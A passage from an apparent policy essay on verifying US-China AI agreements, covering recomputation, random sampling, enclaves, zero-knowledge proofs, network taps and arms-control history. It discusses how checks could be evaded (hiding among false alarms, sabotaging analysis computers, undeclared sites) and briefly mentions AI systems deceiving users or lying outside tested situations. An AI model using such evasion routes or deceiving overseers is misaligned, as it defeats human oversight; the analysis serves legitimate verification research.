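A verifier can check one customer's request to a model without looking at any other, but each step of training starts from the weights that the previous step produced. To repeat step 50,000, the verifier needs the data for that step, the weights from the end of step 49,999, and enough chips to run the computation. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a partial solution for a customer who pays a company to fine-tune a model, which means training a finished model further. The company divides the work into blocks and records the state of the model at each boundary, so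 the customer can repeat any block without repeating those before it. The protocol accepts results within a set margin of error. That may satisfy a customer, but a government would have to worry about what a rival could hide within the margin.

Training also produces most of its traffic inside the building, as thousands of chips exchange results after every step. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that taps at the building's edge would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the price of the data centre, while optical taps on the internal links would cost about 0.2 to 1.5 per cent. For a $10 billion data centre, that is under $1 million at the edge and $20 million to $150 million inside. The internal taps would probably have to sample the traffic because there is too much to record. Many of the shortest links are copper, whose signals a passive splitter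 cannot copy, and tapping them would need help from the companies that make the switches or other parts.

Cankaya recommends starting with inference and relying on tests of finished models until the methods for checking training are ready. An early agreement could therefore use recomputation to check the claim about the served model and, to some extent, the claim about inference. Checking the claim about agreed code and data would have to come later, even though that claim is the one that most directly concerns how a developer makes a more powerful model.

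### What a random sample can rule out

The verifier can repeat a random sample of a data centre's work rather than all of it, because the sample can put a limit on how much cheating has gone unnoticed. If a share *p* of the records break the rules, a randomly chosen record is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* randomly chosen records are all clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose *n* checks find nothing wrong. The verifier wants to know how large *p* could be before a clean result became unlikely, with a probability of only 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

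*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 300 checks find nothing, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the records break the rules. Those 300 checks give only slightly less assurance for a billion records than for a thousand, which is why Cankaya thinks even slow methods of checking could be practical.

The table applies the formula to an example from Cankaya's draft, a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers about 17 billion requests a day. The third column is based on the assumptions that every record represents the same amount of computing and that the chips behind the false records were secretly doing other work.

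| Clean checks | Share of violations ruled out | Equivalent in chips | Chance of catching a one-in-a-million violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1% | 2,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | 200 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | Above 0.03% | 60 | 1% |
| 3 million | Above 0.0001% | Less than 1 | 95% |

Sampling works well against violations that need a lot of computing. Baker and colleagues define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months. A cheater could not hide use on that scale among these records for long if the verifier made 10,000 checks a day.

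Random checking works badly against rare outputs. If one in a million of the fleet's 17 billion daily answers is forbidden, 10,000 random checks each day have about a 1 per cent chance of including any of the 17,000 forbidden answers. A cheater who did this every day for a year would have about a 97 per cent chance of being caught. But a terrorist group might need only one good answer about how to make a pathogen, and the chance that a day's checks would include a single forbidden answer is about one in 1.7 million.

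The formula also assumes that checks detect every violation they cover. If they miss half, the limit doubles to about 6/*n*. Recomputation should be reliable here, since an answer either matches or doesn't. Deciding whether an answer helped someone plan a cyberattack takes judgement. Cankaya suggests that AI systems in the sealed room could do this, but they will sometimes be wrong. If they wrongly flag one innocent answer in a thousand, 10,000 checks a day will produce about ten false alarms. Commenters on the draft pointed out that a cheater could hide among these alarms, because inspectors will learn to ignore them.

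*Residual uncertainty* is the chance of undetected cheating that remains after all checks. More checks can make this chance very small for a forbidden training run. For a ban on answers that a model rarely gives, the verifier would do better to test in advance whether the model will give them.

### Secure enclaves

An enclave like the one in AVERI's test of a Google model can produce an *attestation*, a hardware-signed statement that a particular program ran on particular data and gave a particular result. The technology industry calls this approach confidential computing.

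Enclaves are the most mature of the privacy-preserving tools. Recent Nvidia chips already support them, so many developers would not need new hardware. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. The three inspected a piece of code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Ben Harack, lead author of the Oxford report on verification, thinks regulators and companies could use this approach at scale today.

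Harack also suggests that developers could use an enclave to show that their models will not lie to customers or regulators in their written reasoning. This seems too optimistic. An enclave could prove that a model passed a test for lying, but the model might still lie in situations the test did not cover.

The attestation is also only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it. Harack thinks enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but would not rely on them against a determined effort by the United States or China. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral data centre that both governments oversee. The prover would compute on its own machines and commit to hashes of its data, and the neutral centre would later check that data. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that a scalable system of this kind may take a few years of intense effort. Cankaya's sealed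 room does a similar job inside the prover's building, so the weights never have to leave the building.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that shows a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could use one to prove that a hidden model, identified by its hash, produced a particular answer to a particular request. The verifier would only need to check the proof, so neither side would have to trust an enclave or build a sealed room. Most current proof systems hide the model's weights but reveal its architecture, such as the number of layers.

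The obstacle has been the time needed to produce proofs. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, a 2024 paper on auditing training, a system from 2021 took more than eight minutes to prove a model's results for just 20 images. Practical proofs of training existed only for very simple statistical models. Proofs of inference have since become much faster. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system for language models that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. Proving every chatbot answer this way would be slow, but a random audit needs proofs for only a few.

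At this speed, one chip can produce about 108 proofs a day. Setting aside 100 of the fleet's 200,000 chips for proofs would use 0.05 per cent of the hardware and allow about 11,000 checks a day. If all passed, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of the answers broke the rules. Cankaya extends the calculation to a model 100 times larger. If proving time keeps growing as it did in zkLLM's tests, each proof would take ten times as long, and the same number of checks would need 1,000 chips.

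Based on these figures, proofs look closer to practical use than they are reputed to be, though the calculation for larger models is an extrapolation. Many requests to current models also involve far more than 2,048 tokens. In addition, the proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips round their results at every step, so the two calculations give slightly different answers. Researchers have not yet found an efficient way to include the rounding in the proofs. Cankaya treats the proofs as a second plan, to replace the sealed room if they improve enough.

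### Guarantees built into the hardware

Engineers could also build the check into the equipment. A proposed device called *FlexHEG* (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) would sit next to an AI chip, inspect the data going in and out, and compare it with the declared use. Some versions could also block work that breaks a rule. Because the device would be programmable, governments could change the rules without replacing the chip.

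A flexHEG could give a more direct guarantee than a tap at the edge of the building because it would monitor each chip's activity, but it would take longer to introduce. Baker and colleagues note that the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware around the chip, and flexHEG is still a proposal, not yet used in large data centres. Both governments would also have to vet the same device, which Cankaya considers close to impossible between rivals. If Cankaya is right, flexHEG may be better suited to a government checking companies under its own laws than to a treaty.

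### Six layers and three families

No single method covers everything, so Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on published research and 18 expert interviews. They intend each layer, once complete, to verify compliance without the others.

| Layer | How it would work | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their own work | Most detailed view | Governments may distrust the supplier and need to replace insecure chips |
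| Network taps, including flexHEGs | Devices compare traffic between chips with declared uses | Some versions fit existing chips | Strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total work, and trusted computers repeat part of it | Could fit existing chips | Technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Governments could start soon | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
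| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Relatively simple | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted signals | One state may be able to do it alone | Other states can't easily confirm the findings |

Power meters illustrate why the layers have to be used together. Suppose the meters suggest that a cluster did 100 units of work, but the operator's records account for only 80. The missing 20 might be hidden training, or the chips might have spent part of the time waiting for data. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a cluster should run as an unsolved research problem. An inference-only check that has to account for 95 per cent of the computation would need a much better estimate than the one in this example. Taps and recomputation could help by showing how many requests the chips processed.

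The benefit of several layers depends on whether they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss 30 per cent of violations and their failures are unrelated, together they miss only 9 per cent. But taps and sensors both need trusted computers to analyse what they record, so an agent who sabotaged those computers might defeat both. Whistleblowers are more likely to provide a separate check, because tampering with equipment doesn't stop an engineer from reporting a violation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get round the technical layers until much more research and testing has been done on them.

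Shih and colleagues divide the field into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Going by the names, interviews and whistleblowing would belong to the first group, zero-knowledge proofs to the second, and network taps to the third. The three approaches are better seen as parts of one system than as alternatives. Cankaya's design, for example, uses taps to collect evidence, could use proofs to examine it, and has inspectors make sure that no cable bypasses the taps.

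### The pilots of 2026

Amodo is building a recomputation system with network taps on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The system uses DiFR, a method that checks whether an answer came from the claimed model, allowing for small rounding differences. DiFR saves time by processing the whole answer at once instead of generating it again token by token. Amodo is also working on ways to hash traffic, measure power use and wipe memory.

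Lucid Computing's test site uses servers with the older H100 chip. The government-funded team that attacks the system also has authority over the test plan, so the company can't limit the trial to attacks it expects the system to survive.

Amodo's account of the two projects, written after 28 July 2026, gives no results from either, so it has no figures on how often the checks catch a cheater, how often they raise a false alarm, or how much they slow the chips. Even good results from a few racks would not show whether the methods work on 100,000 chips or more, the scale Cankaya and colleagues have in mind.

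To wipe a machine's memory, the verifier fills it with random data and then asks for pieces of that data at short notice. If the machine had kept something else, such as the weights from a secret training run, it wouldn't have room for all the random data. Cankaya estimates that wiping takes tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips, and hours for their disks. That is too slow for the strict version of the inference-only check, which would require wiping the memory every few minutes.

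### What these methods would miss

All the technical checks described so far assume that the verifier knows where the chips are. Suppose a state declares 200,000 chips and hides another 20,000 in an uninspected building. Taps, enclaves and proofs could all work perfectly at the declared sites and detect no violations while the state trained a forbidden model in the hidden building. A strict regime might even encourage this, since cheating would be hardest at the declared sites.

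Cankaya's design leaves out undeclared sites, a problem whose solutions Cankaya considers more political than technical. A commenter on the draft pointed out that governments would need at least a chip-tracking system that both sides trusted, and Cankaya agreed. Scher and colleagues include chip tracking in their proposed treaty. Tracking new chips from the factory would be easier than finding those already sold, and a state could still under-report its existing stock. Intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and satellite images might help find a hidden site, but none can prove that no such site exists.

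Some violations could also happen at a declared site without leaving a false record. An AI system might deceive its users or pursue its own aims through ordinary answers. If the operator recorded those answers honestly, recomputation would reproduce them and the hashes would match.

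## The case that verification needs a political agreement first

If network taps, sealed rooms and cryptographic proofs all worked as intended, and no data centres were hidden, two governments could check almost any promise about AI training. They would still have to decide whether they wanted limits at all, and how much remaining doubt they could accept. People who put political agreement first, as Xiao does, think decisions like these are the real obstacle. The Cold War talks on banning nuclear tests are some of the best evidence for this view.

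### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some signals would stay in doubt unless inspectors visited the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Each number was a government's judgement of how much doubt to accept, and neither came from a technical expert, as Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative*. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty wording, and they never agreed on a full ban. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspection.

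An invented example shows why seismology could not settle the number of inspections. Suppose that instruments record 100 doubtful signals a year, that ten of them come from secret tests, and that inspectors choose sites at random. Three visits have a 27 per cent chance of reaching at least one test site, and seven have a 53 per cent chance. If a one-in-three chance of getting caught would deter the other side, seven visits are enough and three are too few. If the other side expects to gain so much from secret testing that only a 78 per cent chance would deter it, neither number is enough. A seismologist can calculate the chance of catching a test, but not the level of risk that would deter Moscow. The Stimson Center says more generally that whether a treaty is judged verifiable depends on assumptions about the other side's motives, the military value of cheating and the possible responses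 to it.

The two governments also disagreed about whether verification or disarmament should come first. SIPRI's *Verification*, a Cold War study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that Washington regarded promises to disarm as empty without assured control. Moscow thought that checking military activities before anyone had disarmed was close to espionage. Dong's proposal is closer to the old American position, although she makes it from Beijing.

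### Who decides what is adequate

The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has studied these arguments in the most detail. In *The Politics of Verification*, she follows the test-ban negotiations from the Eisenhower administration to the Clinton administration. In a later essay, *Re-thinking the Unthinkable* (2019), she argues that the amount of verification an agreement needs depends on political beliefs about matters such as how useful nuclear weapons are and how states behave towards each other. Technical evidence can't settle disagreements about these beliefs. At best, one set of assumptions dominates for a while, or groups with different assumptions support the same agreement for different reasons.

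American standards for verifying nuclear agreements changed during the Cold War. In the first nuclear decade, the United States insisted that intrusive inspections be proven effective before it would accept any limits, and the talks deadlocked. In 1961 the strategists Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin proposed a looser standard. They and their colleagues considered verification "adequate" for a limited agreement if it could deter or detect militarily significant violations in time to prevent harm to national security. Under that standard, a state could often rely on its own satellites and sensors, and small violations could go unnoticed. This reasoning supported several later agreements. In the 1970s, however, critics argued that the Soviets were using arms control to lull the West, and in 1980 Americans elected a president whose officials saw Soviet leaders as the main danger. Gallagher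 thinks such assumptions usually changed for political reasons, rather than because anyone had disproved them.

The argument over cavity decoupling shows how a real technical problem can serve a political purpose. A state can muffle the seismic signal of an underground test by exploding the bomb inside a large enough cavity. Estimates of how well this would work depended on uncertain assumptions about the rock, the digging, and whether the evader could contain the explosion and hide other signs of it. According to Daley, opponents of a test ban could choose the assumptions most favourable to the evader and treat any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters could stress how hard cheating would be and the consequences of getting caught. SIPRI complains that both camps exaggerate, with enthusiasts boasting that satellites can read licence plates from 200 kilometres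 up and alarmists inventing bizarre ways to evade any monitor.

Technical talks can also change political beliefs. From 1982 to 1990 the superpowers renegotiated the verification rules for two treaties limiting nuclear tests, which neither had ratified but both had observed since 1977. Politics decided how much evidence was enough. Van Der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The politics of verification*, conclude that the talks showed how people can misuse technical arguments to promote a political agenda. But they also found that the talks produced new procedures and changed attitudes about whether the Soviets were complying.

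The same violation can also matter more in one country than in another. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification*, which discusses a proposed ban on producing material for nuclear bombs, observes that secret material for 30 more weapons would not entirely upset the balance if a state already had 200 or 300, but that material for even one or two would be significant for a state with none. Similarly, a hidden AI training run may not matter much if the other side already has a comparable model, but it could matter a great deal if it produces the first model of its kind.

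### Why states refuse inspectors

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, offer an explanation that depends less on domestic politics. An arms race is expensive for both sides, so both would be better off with an agreement that preserved the balance of power with fewer weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often don't make such agreements because they refuse to let in inspectors, who would see too much beyond what they came to verify. They find the usual explanation, that each state fears the other will cheat, inadequate because a state could prove its compliance by allowing inspections.

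In their model, one state may try to build a weapon in secret while another state watches it. Let λ be the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period and τ the chance that the watcher notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. Once the weapon exists, everyone knows. *S* is the benefit of the deal, which the cheater can lose, *G* is what it gains from having the weapon rather than being caught without it, and *k* is the cost of trying. Ignoring a small discount for future gains, the watched state can be kept from cheating if:

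[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that λ is 0.1, *S* is 10, *G* is 40 and *k* is 1. The right-hand side is 3 and the left-hand side is 1 + 9τ, so the watcher must notice at least 22 per cent of attempts. If the weapon is worth 80 instead of 40, the right-hand side rises to 7 and the watcher must notice at least 67 per cent. This minimum share is the *transparency requirement*.

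There is also a maximum, the *security requirement*, on how much inspection the watched state can safely allow. Inspectors who look for one weapon may learn where others are, how well they work and how to destroy them. If the watching state learns enough, it may do better by attacking or racing ahead than by keeping the deal, so the watched state will refuse that much inspection. If the most it can safely allow would reveal 50 per cent of attempts, a deal is possible when the minimum is 22 per cent but not when it is 67 per cent. A more valuable weapon also lowers the maximum, because the watched state has more to gain by expelling the inspectors and building it openly.

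Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries:

- **Between the world wars,** the great powers limited large warships without any inspections, because battleships took years to build and spies could easily see them. Limits on armies and aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain refused them partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.
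- **During the Cold War,** most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, but after satellites improved, the superpowers agreed on limits in the 1970s.
- **After the Gulf War,** Iraq obstructed inspectors although it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996. The office that had hidden those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.

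American officials took Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as evidence that it was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Baker and colleagues mention that an AI agreement could presume a violation when a state turns inspectors away, and the Iraq case is a warning about that rule.

The theory fits these cases well, but in one of them the politics is hard to separate from the trade-off. In the early 1980s American negotiators proposed letting inspectors visit missile sites anywhere and at any time, but American officials later decided they could not accept such inspections at home. Soviet political leaders concluded that their generals' objections had more to do with bureaucracy and incompetence than with protecting military power. Both governments then accepted narrower inspections. The risk of inspection had fallen partly because the inspections were better designed and partly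 because Soviet leaders no longer believed their generals' objections.

Coe and Vaynman reject the view, which they associate with Gallagher, that domestic politics is the main obstacle to a deal. They argue that hawks are an obstacle only because states refuse the inspections that would satisfy them. In their model, a deal is always possible if monitoring reveals only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. This helps Dong's case, because if engineers could build checks that expose no other secrets, they would remove the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman consider most important.

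However, the model assumes that every arms race is a pure loss, so both sides have something to gain from a deal. That may not be true of AI, because a system that a general wants may also be a company's best product. In a footnote, the paper considers a ban on all motor vehicles, which would have been easier to monitor in the 1930s than a ban on military ones. It notes that the loss to the civilian economy might have ruled out such a deal, and that the model leaves this loss out. A limit on AI training could fail for the same reason, even if checking it were perfectly safe.

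### Where the technology makes politics harder

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 weapons technologies to find which are hardest to inspect without exposing secrets. They looked at how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses (*distinguishability*) and how widely armies and industries use the technology (*integration*). Inspectors must look more closely when distinguishability is low, and they will see more secrets in the process if integration is high.

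| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or limited inspections |
| **Military use is hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970 and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

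A technology can move from one category to another. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit both. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets were larger, so American negotiators dropped the demand. Satellites moved in the opposite direction, because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Several attempts to ban anti-satellite weapons failed.

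Biotechnology is the closest parallel to AI in the bottom-right category, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no standing system for checking compliance. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the building around it may contain trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Governments tried and failed to negotiate a verification protocol, which Daley attributes partly to ordinary politics, including disputes over commercial secrets, biodefence and export controls. The technology made these disputes harder to settle because inspectors would have needed close access to what companies and governments wanted to hide.

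Investigators also need the host country's cooperation. The cause of a suspicious anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 remained a mystery until relations with Moscow thawed, according to Chayes (2006), in *Arms Control and Verification*. Tools such as environmental sampling work only at close range and may fail from even 20 kilometres away, so a better sampling kit would not have helped an investigator whom the Soviet Union kept out of the city.

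Vaynman and Volpe predict that AI will also fall into the dead zone. Inspectors would have to examine the inner workings of AI systems to tell military ones from civilian ones, and those workings could reveal secrets about many other weapons and products. This argument is strong against an agreement that bans only military AI, but weaker against a limit on all large training runs, because an inspector would need to know only the size of a run, not its purpose. Some secrets would still be at risk, since the same cluster may also serve an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements, and they recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible.

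Governments could instead limit what AI systems do without restricting their development. Other states can observe the effects of an attack more easily than they can observe the system behind it. But, as Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge, a state can then respond only after the damage is done.

### How one problem makes the next one worse

Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, published his essay on 19 August 2026, six days after Dong's. He mainly argues that in AI these problems feed one another, so solving one can make another worse.

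He tests the idea on an imagined treaty. Under it, the United States and China may carry out a training run above an agreed amount of computation only if the run is declared in advance and monitored. Laboratories and cloud companies keep records that reveal tampering. A secretariat that both governments control compares the records with lists of chips and can ask for access when something looks wrong. The treaty gives each side warning of what the other is about to build without capping anyone's AI, so it is a smaller concession than a cap and should be easier to accept.

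Here is how the loop might develop under this treaty, with invented figures for a cluster of 100,000 chips in the United States:

1. **Fear of spying restricts access.** Hourly records would show how often the chips fail, when a laboratory starts its experiments and how fast the country could move chips to military work. Washington agrees to provide only monthly totals.
2. **Restricted access leaves doubt.** The monthly totals account for the cluster's work to within 3 per cent, so up to 3,000 chips could be training an undeclared model.
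3. **Doubt raises the standard.** Chinese officials who dislike the treaty say that 3,000 chips could train something dangerous over a year. They insist that the secretariat account for 99.9 per cent of the work.
4. **The higher standard requires more access.** The secretariat asks for hourly records and visits to the site. Washington now has more reason to fear spying than it had at the start.

AI speeds up the loop. Software that finds hidden training runs in the records can also find other secrets there, especially if it combines the records with satellite images, hiring data and power use. Before handing over records, a government must also consider what a rival's future systems might extract from them. The threshold also becomes less useful over time. If better algorithms halve the computation needed to train a given model every year, after three years a run at one-eighth of the threshold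 can produce a model that once needed a run at the full threshold. Developers can also improve some models' answers without a new training run by letting the models compute for longer when in use.

The loop is plausible, but it continues only if each extra piece of access worries the inspected state more than it reassures the inspecting one. A check that raised the chance of detection without revealing anything else would stop it at the fourth step. Reciprocity can also limit how much access states demand, as it did when American officials realised that inspections anywhere and at any time would apply to their own factories. In AI, this limit would be weaker if one side had far more secrets to protect than the other.

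Daley himself says the case holds only if both governments want the warning. They might want it if neither expects a small lead to last, and if a surprise could force either into a costly emergency response. A country that expected a permanent lead would have no reason to sign. During the Cold War, fear helped give both sides an interest in restraint. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that nothing comparable has since happened between the United States and China or Russia to convince them that failing to limit their weapons could be catastrophic.

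### Separating the evidence from the secrets

Daley's main remedy is *filterability*. A system is filterable if it separates the evidence of compliance from everything else, and if the inspected state can check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A promise by inspectors to ignore what they see doesn't meet this standard. Cankaya's design partly meets it, because the operator can see a copy of every hash that leaves the building.

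An inspector who may keep asking yes-or-no questions can learn a great deal. Suppose a secretariat asks whether a cluster used less than half its capacity last month. That answer reveals little, but if the secretariat may then ask about a quarter or three-quarters, and keep halving the range, ten answers will reveal the figure to within about 0.1 per cent of capacity. The parties would therefore have to agree on the questions in advance, or at least limit how many each side may ask. Daley wants a technical body to test how much information leaks through repeated questions and through combination with other data. He also wants limits on how long inspectors may keep what they collect.

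Daley cites recent research on minimal disclosure that offers a way to measure and reduce such leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He doesn't think this shows that a whole treaty could be filterable against a hostile government. A treaty also can't control what intelligence agencies infer from other sources. Filterability could widen the gap between the minimum and maximum in Coe and Vaynman's model, but by how much is still guesswork.

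To counter exaggerated doubts, he suggests that experts from both sides test ways of cheating under conditions agreed beforehand. They would disclose their funding, publish ranges of uncertainty and let others repeat the tests, but keep the most useful evasion methods secret. An official who claimed that 3,000 chips could be hidden indefinitely would then have to respond to an estimate based on those tests. A government determined to reject the treaty could still say that any uncertainty was too much, or that it did not trust the panel.

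### What the seismologists achieved

The best historical evidence against the politics-first view is the work of the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that studied how to detect nuclear explosions. Its members spent two decades developing and testing ideas without waiting for governments to agree on a ban. When governments were ready to negotiate the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, they had a tested design to work from. The treaty covers the underground tests left out in 1963, and its verification system includes ideas the group developed.

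This is good evidence that technical work can come before a treaty, but much weaker evidence that it produces one. As Daley notes, the group worked within an established system of arms control. Governments had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s and had already banned tests above ground. The experts knew what they were trying to detect, whereas AI researchers don't yet know whether a treaty would limit training, dangerous capabilities or particular uses. A well-tested verification system also didn't persuade every government to join. Gallagher records that hopes for American ratification under President Barack Obama gave way to pessimism.

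On-site inspections under the treaty also depend on a political decision. A government that wants one must present its evidence, some of which may be sensitive, and convince 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's Executive Council, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). A clear seismic signal might persuade them, but if the signal were ambiguous, alliances and favours could decide the vote.

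The precedent therefore supports Dong on when to begin the research and Xiao on what finally brings an agreement. Another reason to begin early is that joint experiments would give American and Chinese specialists some practice in working together. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026), from VCDNP, a disarmament centre in Vienna, warns that when arms talks stall, future negotiators may lack the skills to resume them. Daley proposes short rounds of testing, beginning with separate national exercises or unofficial meetings, because AI will change too much in 20 years for a group to work at the seismologists' pace.

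### Catching a training run in time

Even a filterable and politically acceptable system might detect a violation too late. A seismometer detects a nuclear test after the explosion, which can still be useful because a state usually needs more than one test to build an arsenal. But if inspectors discover a training run only after the developer has copied the model, the other government gets no advance warning.

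The table shows how much this matters for a secret 90-day run. It assumes that inspectors have the same chance of noticing the run each day and need 60 days to confirm the violation and get the governments to respond.

| Chance of noticing the run each day | Noticed before it ends | Noticed with at least 60 days left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 26% |
| 5% | 99% | 79% |
| 10% | More than 99% | 96% |

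With a 1 per cent chance of detection each day, inspectors would probably notice the run before it ended, but probably too late to stop it. A faster response would help as much as better sensors. If governments could act within ten days, the chance of detecting the run in time to stop it would rise from 26 per cent to 55 per cent. A cheater could shorten the run by using more chips, but that would make it easier to notice. Slow procedures, such as a vote by 51 governments, could use up much of the time gained from good instruments.

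Daley therefore wants continuous monitoring during training, a fast procedure for challenges, and penalties agreed in advance, such as stricter inspections or the loss of access to the other country's market. These might deter a government that hoped to gain a lead of only a few months. Writing about nuclear disarmament, the Carnegie Endowment (2010) observed that even with perfect verification, other states would still have to deter or defeat a state that chose to break the rules. A government that expected its next model to give it a permanent lead might accept stricter inspections and lost trade, and its rival would need a stronger threat that it was willing to carry out.

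## The objection that shared rules serve one side

Even a government that was sure of catching every violation in time might refuse an agreement because it expected the rule itself to leave it weaker. A rule that applies to everyone can still restrict one side far more than the other, or it can give decisions to a body that one side controls. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 accepted the five states that had already tested a bomb, including China, as nuclear powers and barred its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. With AI, the Chinese government fears that it will be among the restricted states.

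A shared limit on training, for example, could serve one side. Suppose, using invented figures, that the largest American training run so far used 100 units of computation and the largest Chinese run used 40. Suppose also that without a limit these would grow to 1,000 and 200 within two years.

| Rule | Largest American run in two years | Largest Chinese run in two years | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
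| No limit | 1,000 | 200 | 5 to 1 |
| Neither country exceeds its own record | 100 | 40 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Neither country exceeds 100 | 100 | 100 | None |
| Runs above 40 need a licence, and only American companies obtain one | 1,000 | 40 | 25 to 1 |

Inspectors could check compliance with any of these limits without learning whether the limit is fair. A rule that holds each country to its own record can seem unfair to both governments. An American official who expected a lead of 5 to 1 would give up half of it, and a Chinese official who hoped to catch up would have to accept second place for as long as the rule lasts.

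### The Chinese version

Dong's example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic unveiled in April 2026. The company first gave access to selected institutions, then opened the model to the public after adding safeguards. Dong objects to how Americans decide which models are dangerous. Mythos is classified as a frontier system mainly by standards that American institutions wrote for American products, and outsiders can't tell whether the developer assessed the model alone or with others. Dong also thinks access depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records.

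Dong complains that three safety terms now serve a second purpose. A *safety case* is a developer's argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *Responsible scaling* means adding safeguards as models become more capable. A *frontier threshold* is the level at which a model counts as advanced enough for special treatment. Each term describes a sensible precaution, but Dong thinks each also protects favoured companies, controls who may enter a market and makes export controls sound respectable, so it becomes hard to tell which purpose a decision serves.

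American policy gives Dong some support. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an executive order of June 2026 under which security agencies use a classified test of hacking ability to decide what counts as a "covered frontier model". The test is secret because publishing the threshold could reveal what American agencies can do in cyberspace. That is a legitimate reason, but the secrecy also prevents a Chinese developer from checking whether officials set the threshold to cover dangerous models or competitors. The US government has also used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, citing the risk that adversaries would get around its safeguards. On its face, that ban covers citizens of allied countries too, so it fits Dong's complaint about shutting out competitors better than her complaint about camps.

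Her point about safety records is weaker. As the columnist Catherine Thorbecke notes in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, the research group Concordia AI found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety-test results with any release over the past year, so outsiders had no such results for judging the other five.

Xi Jinping made the complaint in more general terms in July 2026. He said the world must keep AI under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above that of others. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. When a reporter asked in November about an AI supply chain agreement the United States had signed with nine countries,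 foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that nobody should divide AI by ideology or form closed, exclusive circles, as 曾 (2026) reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

The same suspicion had already damaged one round of talks. American officials went to Geneva in May 2024 hoping to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Joe Biden's national security adviser during the talks, said in 2026 that Beijing naturally saw any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also thought that Chinese officials were less convinced than Americans that AI would soon match general human intelligence, so the extreme risks seemed abstract to them.

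American supporters of the talks have sometimes made this suspicion more plausible. According to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026), former US officials argued in July 2026 that AI safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but a Chinese official could read it as an admission that the talks are a way to gather intelligence.

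### The American version

Trump objects first to who would make the decisions. He told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The objection has a serious basis, because a global regulator would give many governments a say over technology that only a few countries build. Many of the companies it restrained would be American, and Americans could not vote its officials out.

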